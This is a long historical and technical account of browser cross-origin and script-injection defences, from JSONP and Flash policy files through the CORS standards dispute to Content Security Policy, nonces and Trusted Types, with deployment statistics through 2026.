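Bob Ippolito's blog post *Remote JSON* (2005) describes how a site could get data from another site at the time. It could fetch the data through its own server, which used extra bandwidth and took longer. It could use Flash, a browser plug-in, if the other site published a permission file. The post focuses on a third method, JSONP, which relies on a page's ability to load a script from any server.

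Suppose a page on `shop.example` wants a forecast from `weather.example`:

1. The page defines a function called `showWeather`.
2. It adds a script tag with the address `https://weather.example/today?callback=showWeather`.
3. The weather server replies with one line of JavaScript, `showWeather({"temperature": 12})`.
4. The browser runs that line as part of the shop's page, and the function receives the forecast.

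Yahoo added this method to nearly all its web services in December 2005, as Willison (2005) reported in *JSON and Yahoo!’s JavaScript APIs*.

The weakness is that the reply is a program, which runs with the shop's authority like any script loaded from another site. The weather service therefore has full control of the page, and the shop cannot inspect the reply before it runs.

Providers that returned private data also took a risk, because browsers attached the user's cookies to script requests. In 2007 a hostile page could obtain the contact list of any visitor logged in to Gmail. Dutta (2008), in *Client Side Cross-Domain Security*, explains that Gmail checked the cookie but not whether the requesting page was entitled to the reply. JSONP services later let attackers bypass the allowlists in Content Security Policy, a defence against injected scripts.

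### Flash's permission file

Flash let a site choose which domains' Flash programs could read its content. The site listed those domains in a file called `crossdomain.xml` in its top directory, and Flash fetched this file before making a request to the site. The receiving page got data instead of code, so it did not give the other site control of the page.

Flickr, a photo-sharing site, used policy files on `flickr.com` and `www.flickr.com` to give Flash programs from any domain access, so that any developer could use its services. But members also managed their photos on those hosts. A hostile Flash program could read the one-time code in a form, the usual defence against CSRF, and use it to submit a forged request. After the developer Julien Couvreur reported the hole, Flickr moved its services to `api.flickr.com` and removed the policy file from its main host.

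Dutta, who worked on Internet Explorer at Microsoft, blamed wildcards (rules that admit everyone). Sicking (2008), an engineer at Mozilla, pointed out in reply that Flickr's new host still used a wildcard. The mistake had been to use one on a host that also held private pages.

Limiting permission to one directory was not a reliable fix, because an attacker could use an address such as `/bad/visitor/../../victim/secret`, which starts in the permitted directory and ends in another. The group writing CORS planned a similar feature for paths but dropped it in July 2008 because nobody could find a secure way to do it.

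### How a CORS request works

CORS began among companies that built telephone services. A W3C note of June 2005 described an instruction that could be added to an XML file to name the sites allowed to read it. The W3C's Voice Browser group decided that a general security mechanism was outside its scope, and Porter (2005), one of the editors, offered to help any group that would take it on. By February 2007, *Enabling Read Access for Web Resources* (van Kesteren and Porter, 2007) had added an HTTP header that could do the same for any type of file.

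*Cross-Origin Resource Sharing* (van Kesteren, 2013) sets out the final design. Suppose a script on `https://prints.example`, a printing company's site, requests photo albums from `https://photos.example`. The table shows the relevant headers.

| Request | Browser sends | Server returns |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public album | `GET`, with `Origin: https://prints.example` | `Access-Control-Allow-Origin: *` |
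| Preflight before a deletion | `OPTIONS`, with `Origin: https://prints.example` and `Access-Control-Request-Method: DELETE` | `Access-Control-Allow-Origin: https://prints.example`, `Access-Control-Allow-Methods: DELETE` and `Access-Control-Max-Age: 3600` |
| The deletion | `DELETE`, with `Origin: https://prints.example` | `Access-Control-Allow-Origin: https://prints.example` |
| Read a private album | `GET`, with `Origin: https://prints.example` and the user's cookie | `Access-Control-Allow-Origin: https://prints.example` and `Access-Control-Allow-Credentials: true` |

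The first row is a simple request, a kind that web pages could already send to other sites, for example through a form. The browser sends it immediately and then checks the reply. If the permission header is missing or names a different origin, the script gets an error instead of the data. The server has still received the request and may have acted on it, so van Kesteren told sites to keep using one-time codes against CSRF.

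Deleting an album is different because, before CORS, an ordinary page could never send a `DELETE` request to another origin. Developers of older servers might have assumed that any such request came from their own pages. The browser therefore sends a preflight request first, and sends the deletion only if the server's response allows it. An older server does not return the right headers, so the browser never sends the deletion. `Access-Control-Max-Age` lets the browser cache the permission, in this case for an hour.

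In the last row, the script has asked the browser to include cookies. The server must explicitly allow this and name the origin. The browser rejects a wildcard, which would let any page read the private albums of a logged-in user who visited it. Maciej Stachowiak of Apple argued at a W3C meeting that wildcards were enough for public data but had no value for private data (W3C, 2008).

A server can still bypass the ban by accident. The permission header can name only one origin, so a server with several partners has to read the `Origin` header, check it against its own list and copy it into the reply. If a programmer leaves out the check, the server approves requests with cookies from any site, and the browser cannot detect the mistake. Van Kesteren's text allowed a server to match every origin. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2018) titled their empirical study of CORS *We Still Don’t Have Secure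 Cross-Domain Requests*.

### Microsoft's rival proposal

In March 2008, Microsoft submitted its own design, XDomainRequest (XDR), to the W3C in Dutta's *IE Team's Proposal for Cross Site Requests* (2008). It had already included XDR in a test version of Internet Explorer 8. XDR could send only `GET` and `POST` requests, with no cookies or custom headers. A script could read the reply only if the server had marked it as public.

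The group working on CORS, then called Access Control, was angry. A member complained in *IE8 XDomainRequest conspiracy theory* (2008) that Microsoft had developed XDR in secret and ignored more than three years of work. Microsoft had a representative in the group throughout. Dutta sent detailed objections in June, and Sicking answered them point by point.

| Dutta's objection | Sicking's reply |
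|---|---|
| Cookies show who the user is but not which action they chose, so sending them to other sites invites CSRF | CSRF catches sites that forget about requests from elsewhere, whereas a site that opts in to CORS expects them |
| Site owners will set wildcards by mistake | XDR's own permission is a wildcard, and CORS could forbid wildcards with cookies |
| Custom headers could trigger actions on old devices such as home routers | The browser sends them only after the server has agreed |
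| An attacker could point a host name at a different server between the preflight and the request | This trick already works without CORS and allows no new kinds of request |

Sicking had the stronger argument on the last two points, since the preflight is meant to protect servers that were built without CORS in mind. Dutta's argument was stronger on mistakes by sites that did opt in, as Flickr's case had shown.

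They disagreed most about private data. Dutta wanted to leave it out of XDR because public data was all Microsoft was confident it could secure in time for Internet Explorer 8. Sicking replied that developers would share private data whatever browsers did. Some sites already asked users for their passwords to other sites and then logged in as them, which taught people to give their passwords away. Google had a more direct interest in sharing private data. Ian Hickson, who worked there, had said in an online chat that February that Google "basically can't use" cross-site XMLHttpRequest without cookies.

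Dutta also cited Mozilla's decision to remove the feature from a test version of Firefox 3 as evidence that Mozilla shared Microsoft's concerns. Sicking called this "wholly false", but Dutta's reading had some basis. When Mozilla explained the decision, it mentioned wanting to improve the security model for private data, as well as the unfinished specification.

The argument was partly about how much proof a security objection needed. In the blog post *Microsoft*, van Kesteren (2008) wrote that nobody had described a viable attack that browsers did not already allow. Chris Wilson of Microsoft replied in the comments that van Kesteren seemed to count only proven exploits, when designers should also deal with potential threats.

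### The compromise of July 2008

The two sides met at Microsoft's offices at the start of July and simplified CORS. They dropped the XML instruction and replaced lists and patterns of permitted sites with a choice between one origin and a wildcard. They also adopted the ban on using the wildcard for requests with cookies, which Sicking had suggested in reply to Dutta.

Microsoft's engineers said they could change very little in Internet Explorer 8 at that stage, so the discussion turned to which part of CORS the browser could adopt. Hickson offered to concede a disputed point about how scripts would ask for cookies if Microsoft would commit. On 9 July Dutta confirmed that Internet Explorer 8 would follow the rules for public data. According to W3C's *Getting closer to a standard for client-side cross-site requests*, Microsoft's condition was that this part of CORS would not change significantly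 unless new security concerns arose.

In January 2009, Bateman announced in *Completing Access Control support for XDomainRequest* that XDR could also recognise a reply meant for one named origin. A server could now share public data with Internet Explorer and other browsers through the same header, although developers still had to write separate code for XDR. Internet Explorer did not support cookies, preflights or the standard XMLHttpRequest interface for cross-origin requests until version 10. Microsoft described that support in *CORS for XHR in IE10*, which readers were discussing by February 2012. Opera, van Kesteren's employer for most of this period, added CORS only in mid-2012, according to the software company Telerik.

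### The confused-deputy objection

Some researchers thought the compromise had not solved the main problem. Close and Miller (2010) proposed a rival standard, *Uniform Messaging Policy, Level One*, based on the same idea as Hardy's capabilities. Both worked at Google, though Close had been at HP in 2008, when he supported XDR because it avoided ambient authority.

In their example, a page on `customer.example.org` works with `service.example.com`, which tells the page's script where to send its next request. A malicious service supplies the address `https://customer.example.org/deleteImportantStuff`. The script sends the request there, the browser attaches the user's cookie, and the customer's site deletes the data. The service had no permission to delete anything, but it could choose where the customer's script sent a request that did have permission. Checking the `Origin` header would not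 help, because the request comes from the customer's page.

Under Close and Miller's proposal, requests would never carry cookies or an origin. A site would instead issue an unguessable token for a specific action, and the script would include that token in the request. The malicious service could still name the deletion address, but the request would fail without the right token.

Hickson (2010) replied that applications involving several sites could be perfectly safe if developers did not treat knowledge of an identifier as permission. Close thought the necessary checks were impractical in many common cases. In December 2011, Hill (2011), co-chair of the W3C group then responsible for CORS, argued that attackers could already do all this with ordinary forms, so the objection was really to ambient authority on the web and should not delay CORS. Hill added that if the web community later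 decided to restrict that authority, browsers could simply stop accepting cookies in CORS requests.

Hill was probably right that CORS added little to what an attacker could send, but his confidence about changing it later is harder to accept. Sicking had worried in 2008 that if browsers left cookies out at first, sites would come to rely on that, and they could just as easily come to rely on cookies being included.

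In the 2013 text, Van Kesteren made a partial concession, warning that a malicious site could turn the browser into a confused deputy when an application involved more than two origins. For those cases the text recommends tokens without cookies, much as Close and Miller had proposed. But this was advice to developers, which browsers did not enforce.

### Why the vendors converged, and how long it took

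JSONP, the practice of getting data from another site by running its script, gave all the vendors a reason to agree. Microsoft presented XDR as a replacement for it, and Sicking feared that sites would keep using it if CORS was too limited. Browsers could not block those scripts without breaking a large part of the web, so if the vendors had refused to agree, users would have been left with JSONP, the least safe option.

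The design also allowed Microsoft to join in stages. Because sharing public data required only one response header, Internet Explorer 8 could adopt that part while the argument about cookies continued. The release schedule also helped, because Microsoft would have shipped something incompatible if the group had not settled quickly.

Even so, the compromise came three years after the first note, and it was about four more years before Internet Explorer 10 and Opera 12 supported the full design. CORS became a W3C Recommendation, the final stage of the organisation's standards process, on 16 January 2014, more than eight years after the first note.

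After van Kesteren left Opera in 2012, the editing of the CORS text moved to the WHATWG, according to SuikaWiki, a Japanese wiki. CORS became part of the WHATWG's Fetch standard, which also covers the browser's other requests. The WHATWG revises its standards continuously, while a W3C Recommendation is a fixed text covered by the organisation's patent policy. For several years, developers could therefore find two descriptions of the same security rule, one in Fetch and one in the W3C Recommendation.

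In August 2017 the W3C proposed to declare its version obsolete because, according to Veditz of Mozilla, it no longer described what browsers did. One drawback, according to the notice that Herman (2017) forwarded to colleagues, was that newer features in Fetch would fall outside the W3C's patent policy. The W3C's security group was already basing its current work on Fetch, so its own standards now depended on a text that another organisation controlled.

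## 2007–2016: Content Security Policy from proposal to failed deployments

CORS let sites relax the same-origin policy, but it did not prevent cross-site scripting (XSS), in which the attacker's script runs inside the site's own origin. Sites still relied on filters like MySpace's, which attackers kept getting past. Mozilla designed Content Security Policy (CSP) as a second barrier. A site that uses CSP tells the browser which scripts may run on a page, and the browser blocks all others.

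A worm that spread through Yahoo Mail in June 2006 and infected almost 200,000 users shows why filtering was unreliable. Jim, Swamy and Hicks (2007) explain in *Defeating Script Injection Attacks with Browser-Enforced Embedded Policies* that the worm's emails contained an image tag that was harmless as written. Yahoo's filter deleted one attribute from the tag as a precaution, and the text that remained was a working script.

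### The first proposals

Gervase Markham, a developer at Mozilla, had drafted an early version of the idea behind Content Security Policy, called Content Restrictions, by January 2006. In a mailing-list discussion that month, Markham gave the example `Content-Restrictions: 1;script=none`. The 1 was a version number, and the rest told the browser to run no scripts on the page. In a message quoted in *Content Restrictions*, Markham said the aim was to protect users when a site had bugs its developers did not expect. Others in the discussion had different goals, such as letting bloggers on LiveJournal add harmless scripts to their pages.

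Jim and colleagues first published their system, Browser-Enforced Embedded Policies (BEEP), as a technical report in November 2006. They reasoned that the site should write the policy, because its developer knows which scripts a page needs, and that the browser should enforce it, because it can always detect when it is about to run a script. A BEEP page began with a function that the browser called before running each script. In one version, the function computed a hash, a short fingerprint of the script's text, and compared it with a list of approved hashes. In another, it refused any script inside parts of the page that the site had marked as user content.

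By May 2007 there were at least five proposals, which Markham (2007), in *Restricting content*, compared.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | How a site would turn it on |
|---|---|---|
| Content Restrictions | Where scripts may appear, which hosts may supply them, and their access to cookies and other frames | A header or a tag in the page |
| Script Keys | Which scripts may run | A header containing a string that each approved script repeats in a comment |
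| `<jail>` tag | Scripts in one part of the page | A tag around that part |
| BEEP | Anything the site's function rejects | A function at the start of the page |
| Hickson's frames | Scripts and some other features inside an embedded frame | Attributes on the frame |

Two weeks earlier, Hickson (2007) had complained in *Sandboxing ideas* that none of the proposals under discussion clearly stated what problem it would solve. Hickson preferred to build on frames because browsers already isolated them and every new layer of complexity could introduce new bugs.

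Robert Sayre, another developer, started adding Content Restrictions to Firefox anyway. In a comment on Ruderman's *Script restrictions for mitigating XSS vulnerabilities*, he called this an experiment and doubted that the proposal was a good idea. A comment in Mozilla's *Bug 390910* pointed out that a Firefox patch for a similar header contained a list of attributes that could carry scripts, which was sure to go out of date as browsers added features. CSP later avoided that problem by listing what a page could load and refusing everything else.

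### Equal privilege

Brandon Sterne of Mozilla published the direct ancestor of CSP in June 2008 and opened a discussion of it in *Site Security Policy* (2008). The proposal also covered CSRF, by having browsers check with a site before sending it certain requests. Markham worried about the delay this check would add, and Mozilla's 2010 design left the check out.

The more lasting disagreement was about inline scripts, which are written directly into a page. Sterne wanted browsers to ignore all of them. Markham asked whether site authors would find this too restrictive, and Sterne admitted it was the most cumbersome part of the proposal. But browsers had great difficulty telling a developer's inline script from an attacker's, and requiring every script to come from a file on an approved server gave them a clear test. Markham warned that sites would not adopt the policy if it was too cumbersome,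 and wanted it to give them more protection the more work they did.

Mozilla's *Shutting Down XSS with Content Security Policy*, published after about a year of work, explained the reasoning behind the new name and design. XSS was possible because the browser treated everything in a server's response "with equal privilege". A script hidden in a stranger's comment therefore had the same full access to the page as the developer's own script. CSP would let the site tell the browser which content was legitimate.

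Readers were divided on the plan. One commenter compared it to ten years in jail for littering, and LWN's *Mozilla's Content Security Policy* (2009) raised the possibility that it was too heavy-handed. Sterne replied to the commenter that CSP was opt-in, so sites that found it too burdensome could continue as before, without the protection.

### How to read a policy

*Reining in the Web with Content Security Policy* (Stamm, Sterne and Markham, 2010) described the full design. Once a page had a policy, the browser automatically ignored inline scripts, including those in links and in attributes such as `onclick`. It also blocked functions such as JavaScript's `eval`, which run text as code, because an attacker might have supplied the text. The site listed the allowed sources for each kind of content in the policy.

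The following policy for an auction site is adapted from one of their examples. The server sends it as a single header, shown here on separate lines.

```
X-Content-Security-Policy:
  allow 'self';
  img-src *;
  object-src video.example *.cdn.example;
  script-src scripts.auction.example;
  report-uri https://auction.example/reports
```

- `allow 'self'` sets the default. Content that no other line covers must come from the page's own origin.
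- `img-src *` permits images from anywhere, so sellers can use pictures stored on other sites.
- `object-src` permits plug-in content, such as Flash videos, from `video.example` and from any host under `cdn.example`.
- `script-src` permits scripts from one server only. It replaces the default for scripts, so even the auction site's main server cannot supply them.
- `report-uri` gives the address where browsers should report anything they block.

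Suppose the site's filter misses a script that a seller has written into a listing. The browser does not run it because it is inline. If the seller instead adds a tag that loads a script from `evil.example`, the browser does not fetch the file, because `script-src` does not include that host. The browser then sends the site a report containing the blocked address, the rule that blocked it, and the headers of the visitor's original request. Those headers can include cookies, so the browser sends the report only to an address within the site's own domain.

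To run a script, the seller would have to add a tag that points to an approved server and also control what that server returns. Mozilla expected this to be extremely difficult.

### The trial behind the promise of easy adoption

Stamm and colleagues wrote that sites could adopt CSP easily and gradually. They tested this on a private copy of Mozilla's site for browser add-ons. A quick scan found 125 inline script tags, 182 event-handling attributes, 18 script links and 61 places where text might become code. The three researchers had not worked on the site before, but they changed most of these in about four hours. They then browsed the site with both automatic restrictions on and saw no violations.

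The trial showed that CSP's own designers could remove the inline scripts from one moderately sized site. It provided little evidence about the allowlists, because the site apparently loaded nothing from other hosts: nothing broke when the three designers limited all content to the site's own host. Many commercial sites, however, depended on advertisements and visitor statistics from other companies, and a commenter on Mozilla's announcement had predicted that CSP would interfere with advertising. The paper conceded that writing a policy by hand might be difficult for more complex sites, and suggested that someone build a tool to do it.

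Gradual adoption depended on three features. Browsers without CSP would ignore the header, so a site could send it before every browser supported it. A site could also use a report-only mode, in which browsers reported violations without blocking anything. Finally, it could turn off the inline-script restriction until its developers had moved their scripts into separate files.

The first two features worked much as promised, but the third had a serious drawback. A policy that allows all inline scripts also allows those an attacker injects, so it gives almost no protection against XSS. Markham had wanted each piece of work to add protection, but a site that moved 90% of its inline scripts to external files and left the restriction off for the rest was still exposed.

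### The experimental header

Mozilla called its header `X-Content-Security-Policy` because developers traditionally put "X-" before the name of a header that was not yet a standard. Florian Weimer objected in April 2009, in a discussion that Sterne (2009) had opened with *Content Security Policy*, a final call for comments. He warned Mozilla against the prefix because the name was "going to stick around" and would prevent standardisation. Sterne thought the prefix made sense until a standards group took over the work.

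That took more than two years. Mozilla had sent an early version to a W3C group in 2008, but the group never changed its charter to include it. In the meantime, Mozilla shipped an experimental implementation in Firefox 4. Barth was writing another for WebKit, the engine behind Safari and, at that time, Chrome, and called its header `X-WebKit-CSP`. In May 2011, he planned to drop the prefix once the specification seemed stable (Barth, 2011, *New feature*). Twitter had publicly shown interest by then, and Chrome's bookmark manager was already using CSP.

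The W3C published its first draft, *Content Security Policy* (Sterne and Barth, 2011), on 29 November 2011. The draft gave the header its permanent, unprefixed name and replaced `allow` with `default-src`, but noted that browsers still used experimental header names. Internet Explorer 10's preview version had adopted Mozilla's name, so a site had to send its policy under two names to cover all the browsers with experimental support. Weimer was therefore right that the prefix would last, at least for a few years, but wrong that it would prevent a standard. Mozilla's *Security/CSP* now describes the company's original specification as old and deprecated.

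Sterne and Barth were also more cautious than Mozilla had been. They told developers to expect a "non-trivial amount of work" to apply CSP to existing sites and to use it as an additional defence rather than the main one.

The formal standard took another five years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 November 2011 | First draft of version 1.0 |
| 15 November 2012 | Version 1.0 becomes a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which the W3C asks for implementations |
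| 13 December 2012 | First draft of version 1.1, later renamed Level 2 |
| 19 February 2015 | Level 2 becomes a Candidate Recommendation |
| 26 January 2016 | First draft of Level 3 |
| 15 December 2016 | Level 2 becomes a Recommendation |

CSP 1.0 did not become a Recommendation. The W3C Web Application Security Working Group reported in its request to advance Level 2 that it had decided to retire version 1.0 as a note. At the time of the request, Level 2 had only one complete implementation. Version 1.1 had added rules partly to make CSP easier to deploy (W3C, 2014). When the W3C finished Level 2, it had been working publicly on a successor for almost eleven months.

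### What Google found in 2016

Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and two other Google employees examined how well websites' policies worked in practice in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016). They used a Google search index of about 100 billion pages on a billion host names. The abstract reports policies on 1,680,867 hosts, while the body reports 1,664,019. Both figures are less than 0.2% of the host names.

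About a million of those hosts ran one of five e-commerce applications, each with only a few different policies. More than 600,000 were small shops on Alibaba's platform that all had the same policy. The researchers counted each distinct policy once, which left 26,011. An automated tool then checked whether each policy would stop an attacker who had found an XSS flaw in a page from running a script.

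| Distinct policies | Number | Allow all inline scripts | Allow scripts from any host | Do not restrict plug-ins | Allowlist an unsafe domain | Can be bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26,011 | 84.38% | 22.12% | 12.04% | 75.81% | 94.72% |
| Enforced and aimed at XSS | 22,425 | 87.63% | 21.48% | 9.40% | 79.17% | 94.68% |
| Strict | 2,437 | 0% | 0% | 14.28% | 41.65% | 51.05% |

Many policies failed in more than one way, so the causes add up to more than the totals. The first row includes report-only policies and others that were not meant to stop XSS, so 94.68% is a fairer measure of failure than the better-known 94.72%. Of the 22,425 policies meant to stop XSS, 1,193 passed the test. All 1,193 were in the strict group, which excluded policies with obvious mistakes, such as allowing all inline scripts.

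The abstract also reports that 99.34% of hosts with CSP gained no protection against XSS. This figure counts hosts instead of distinct policies, so it mostly reflects the policies set by the five e-commerce applications and should not be combined with the other percentages. It means that about 11,000 hosts in the whole index had a policy that might stop an XSS attack.

The plug-in failures happened because the W3C made the default rule optional. Mozilla had made it compulsory in 2009, because Sterne foresaw that developers might assume an unwritten default was stricter than it was. If the rule was missing, the browser would load almost nothing, and the developer would notice at once. In the W3C's version, if a site restricted scripts but set neither a default nor a plug-in rule, plug-ins were unrestricted, and an attacker could inject a Flash file that ran JavaScript in the page. The site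 still appeared to work, so the developer had no reason to suspect a mistake.

The tool tested whether an attack would work if a page had a flaw, and did not look for actual attacks. It also counted some limited bypasses as complete. At 61% of the unsafe JSONP addresses, an attacker could only call functions that already existed on the page, though the researchers considered this equally harmful in practice. But the tool checked for only a few kinds of bypass, so the true failure rate was probably higher.

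### Why trusting a domain meant trusting everything on it

The tool could bypass about half of the strict policies, even though they avoided the obvious mistakes. Most of these bypasses were possible because the allowlist included an unsafe domain.

A developer who allowed `maps.example` usually wanted one script from it. But the browser checked only where a file came from, so the policy approved every file on that domain that the browser could run as a script. An attacker could choose any of them, including files the developer had never heard of. The researchers describe several kinds that were useful to attackers:

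- JSONP services let an attacker choose which function the returned script calls. The researchers found such services on 194,908 domains.
- AngularJS, a popular programming library, looks for templates in the page and carries out the instructions in them. An attacker who can add text to the page can load the library and write a template for it. The researchers found copies on 101,330 domains.
- Some error messages, data files and user uploads contain text chosen by an outsider that a browser can also read as JavaScript.

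These files were harmless on a web without CSP, so the companies that hosted them had no reason to remove them, and some may not have known that other sites' policies depended on their domains. Of the 15 domains that policies allowed most often for scripts, the researchers could use 12 to bypass a policy outright. Two more worked only if the policy also allowed text to be run as code, as about four-fifths of policies did. The researchers could not use the remaining domain, `connect.facebook.net`. Nine of the 15 belonged to Google, the researchers' employer.

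Longer lists made the problem worse, because a single unsafe domain was enough to defeat a policy. If each domain independently has a 10% chance of hosting an unsafe file, a list of 12 domains has a 1 − 0.9¹² chance, or about 72%, of including at least one unsafe domain. The median policy in the study listed 12 hosts, and an attacker could bypass 94.8% of policies of that length. The longest list had 512 hosts. Removing the unsafe JSONP and AngularJS files from the ten most popular domains would have made little difference, because an attacker could still have bypassed 66% of all policies through the remaining hosts.

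CSP Level 2 let developers approve a directory or a single file instead of a whole domain, but attackers could easily bypass this limit. Many sites have redirectors, addresses that send the browser on to another address, and the W3C had relaxed the path check after a redirect to solve a privacy problem. If a policy allowed all of `shop.example` and one file on `maps.example`, an attacker could use a redirector on `shop.example` to load any other file from `maps.example`.

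### Why sites struggled to write good policies

In 2014, Weissbacher, Lauinger and Robertson studied the slow adoption of CSP in *Why Is CSP Failing?* According to Weichselbaum and colleagues' summary of the study, only 1% of the 100 most popular sites used CSP at the time. The three researchers tried to write policies for three sites and found it very difficult to produce even a first version, because a secure policy required extensive changes to the sites. The sample was small, and the study relied on the researchers' own attempts instead of asking developers about their difficulties. Still, the result contrasts sharply with Mozilla's four-hour trial and helps explain why so many policies in the 2016 data allowed all inline scripts. Weichselbaum and colleagues suggest that some of those sites were still rewriting their code.

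Developers also spent effort on rules that did little for security. Janc (2016), one of the Google researchers, told the W3C group that restricting where images could load from almost never helped, although more than three-quarters of the distinct policies did so. Each of these rules could break the site when an address changed. Janc wanted the group to focus on the few parts of CSP that improved security and to make their purpose clearer to developers.

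Even Google's specialists could not keep an allowlist safe. In February 2015 they gave Google Maps Activities, an application with four million monthly users, a policy that listed approved servers. They had to make five major revisions to the policy that year as the application and the services it used changed. The list grew to 15 long paths, at least one of which led to a JSONP service that an attacker could exploit. The team then replaced the list with nonces, which are one-time codes that mark each approved script. This approach is similar to Markham's Script Keys.

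## 2016–2026: Protections left to websites and protections browsers switched on

After replacing its lists of trusted script servers with nonces, Google added Trusted Types, a browser feature against attacks that nonces often miss. Each website had to adopt both features separately. During the same decade, browser makers tried changing the rules for every site at once, most notably for cookies.

### Nonces and strict-dynamic

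A nonce approves particular script tags in a single copy of a page. The site's server generates a new random code for each response and puts it both in the CSP header and in the script tags the developer wrote. A policy might look like this:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
  script-src 'nonce-k7Qx2mP9' 'strict-dynamic';
  object-src 'none';
  base-uri 'none'
```

Suppose the page contains `<script nonce="k7Qx2mP9" src="https://maps.example/api.js">`. The browser runs this script because its code matches the one in the policy. An attacker who injects a script tag cannot predict the code, so the browser blocks the injected script even if it comes from `maps.example`. Unsafe files elsewhere on that domain therefore matter much less than under an allowlist. The last two lines of the policy block plug-ins and stop an injected tag from pointing the page's own script addresses at another server.

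A map script from another company usually loads more scripts, and the site's developer cannot put a code in the tags it creates for them. Weichselbaum and colleagues therefore proposed `'strict-dynamic'`, which makes the browser also accept scripts loaded by an approved script. If an approved script takes the next script's address from text an attacker controls, the browser runs the attacker's script too. Weichselbaum (2024), in *Google's Recipe for Scaling (Web) Security*, acknowledged that `'strict-dynamic'` leaves some XSS possible but considered it a good trade-off.

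Google had a strong financial reason to try something new. In a September post recommending the approach, Spagnuolo, Weichselbaum and Ross (2016) wrote that the company had paid outside researchers more than $1.2 million in two years for reporting XSS flaws.

### Trusted Types

Nonces are less effective against DOM-based XSS, in which one of the site's own scripts turns an attacker's text into code. For example, a script might read a setting from the text after the `#` in the page's address and pass it to `eval`. The attacker then only has to send someone a link with a program after the `#`. A site can forbid `eval` in its policy, but many sites depend on it. *Trusted Types* (Kotowicz, 2021) cites a study in which 70% of web applications used `eval` in their own code and 78% used it through other companies' code.

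Browsers have about 60 functions and properties that can turn text into code. On 20 September 2017, West (2017), in *Trusted Types for DOM Manipulation*, proposed having the browser control what scripts could pass to them. Google already did something similar when it compiled its own code. One of the risky properties is `innerHTML`, which inserts HTML into a page. On a site that enforces Trusted Types, it works as follows:

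1. The developer writes a policy, a function that makes text safe, for instance by removing any scripts from it.
2. The browser wraps the policy's output in an object called `TrustedHTML`.
3. A script assigns this object to `innerHTML`, and the browser accepts it.
4. If any script assigns ordinary text instead, the browser reports an error and leaves the page unchanged.

A security reviewer can then focus on the policies instead of searching the whole application for risky assignments. The browser does not check whether the policies' output is safe, so the protection depends on the policies being correct.

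Chrome shipped Trusted Types in May 2020, more than two years before the first public draft of the standard, W3C's *Trusted Types* (2022). Mozilla at first raised a formal objection, according to *Trust Me If You Can* (Roth, Gröber and colleagues, 2024). It changed its position in December 2023, and The Register quoted its engineer Frederik Braun as saying that the feature's "track record" on popular websites had convinced the company. Safari 26 already supported the feature when Wang wrote *Intent to ship* (2025). Firefox 148 followed in February 2026, more than eight years after the feature was proposed.

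Firefox 148 also added `setHTML()`, which removes scripts from HTML before inserting it. Schuster and Braun (2026), in *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*, present it as an easy replacement for `innerHTML` that needs no dedicated security team, but developers still have to make the replacement.

### What happened to XSS at Google

Google's applications had more than 100 XSS flaws a year in data from 2020, according to Weichselbaum, who leads the company's web security team. By July 2024, the team found almost no exploitable XSS flaws in the hundreds of applications that use its recommended frameworks, the shared code developers build on.

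The best-known figures come from Daniel Vogelheim, a Google engineer quoted by The Register in 2023, who said that XSS accounted for 30% of the rewards Google paid for reported flaws in 2018 and 4.1% in 2023. Another Google source, Weichselbaum's *modern security features for web apps*, put the 2018 share at 35.6%. A share of payments is also a poor measure of how many XSS flaws there were, since it falls when Google pays more for other kinds. Vogelheim's percentages therefore don't establish the 86% fall in XSS itself that Report URI's *Google chose CSP* derives from them.

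Vogelheim's more persuasive finding is that all the XSS rewards in 2023 were for sites that had not moved to Trusted Types, and that in three years Google had learned of no XSS on the sites that had. Even this finding does not isolate the effect of Trusted Types, because the same frameworks also made text safe automatically and Google checked the code before release. Kotowicz estimated that Trusted Types could have prevented at least 61% of the DOM-based flaws that those checks missed. The rest came from faulty HTML filters, AngularJS templates and old code that Google had exempted.

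Google achieved this by taking the work away from individual product teams. Weichselbaum warned that filing hundreds of requests asking developers to add a CSP would probably produce policies that attackers could bypass. His team instead built nonces and Trusted Types into frameworks that run more than 300 public applications, so new products had both from the start. It also converted older products, adding Trusted Types to 176 services in 2023 alone.

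Much of the work was in shared code, which Google had to fix only once. Of the 88 incompatible pieces of code that Kotowicz counted, 53 were in Google's own libraries and 15 were in other companies' code. Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, had 108 incompatible places in nearly a million lines, and its developers could easily fix three-quarters of them. Facebook had a harder time. An early test on its main application revealed a long series of violations.

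### How other websites used the same tools

Most websites have no central security team to do this for them. The *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac, an annual survey of the web, found CSP on 21.9% of mobile home pages, up from 18.5% a year earlier. But the most common rules in those policies, which told browsers to use encrypted connections or controlled which sites could display the page in a frame, don't prevent XSS.

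Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* examined a list of the million most popular sites in June 2026. Of the 819,002 that responded, 170,057 had a policy, compared with about 1,400 in 2016. The two surveys give very different impressions of how safe the policies are.

| Feature | HTTP Archive, 2025: share of policies with a `script-src` rule | Report URI, June 2026: share of all policies |
|---|---|---|
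| `unsafe-inline`, which permits inline scripts | 92% | 46.8% |
| `unsafe-eval`, which permits `eval` | 77% | 41.9% |
| Nonces | About 20% | 24.7% |
| `strict-dynamic` | About 10% | 1.6% |

The figures for `unsafe-inline` differ mainly because HTTP Archive left out policies with no `script-src` rule. Report URI included them, so sites that used CSP only to encrypt their connections lowered its percentage. The surveys also covered different sites. Including the extra policies would, on its own, have lowered Report URI's share of policies with nonces too, but that share was higher than HTTP Archive's.

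Modern browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` when a policy also contains a nonce, so neither figure is a failure rate. Google's Cloud Console sends both so that the page still works in very old browsers. But nonces can explain only some of the cases. If 92% of policies with a script rule include `unsafe-inline` and about 20% have a nonce, then at least about 72% include `unsafe-inline` without a nonce. A few of those may list hashes of approved scripts, which also make browsers ignore `unsafe-inline`.

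Report URI sells CSP monitoring, so it benefits if readers conclude that sites need better information about their policies. But its counts come from headers anyone can check, and it publishes the raw data. Its explanation is also plausible, because a developer who removes `unsafe-inline` without finding every inline script will break part of the site.

Only 318 of the policies in Report URI's survey, or 0.2%, required Trusted Types. Yet The Register reported in 2023 that about 10% of page loads in Chrome used the feature, at least in a trial mode. Both figures can be right if a few very busy sites, such as Google's, account for most of the use. A count of websites therefore understates how many people an opt-in protection reaches, though it protects them only on the sites that adopt it.

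Permissions-Policy is a header that lets a site turn off features such as the camera and microphone for a page and anything embedded in it. Only 3.7% of mobile pages sent it in 2025. The most common version, about 12% of these headers, did nothing except opt out of an advertising scheme that Google had already replaced.

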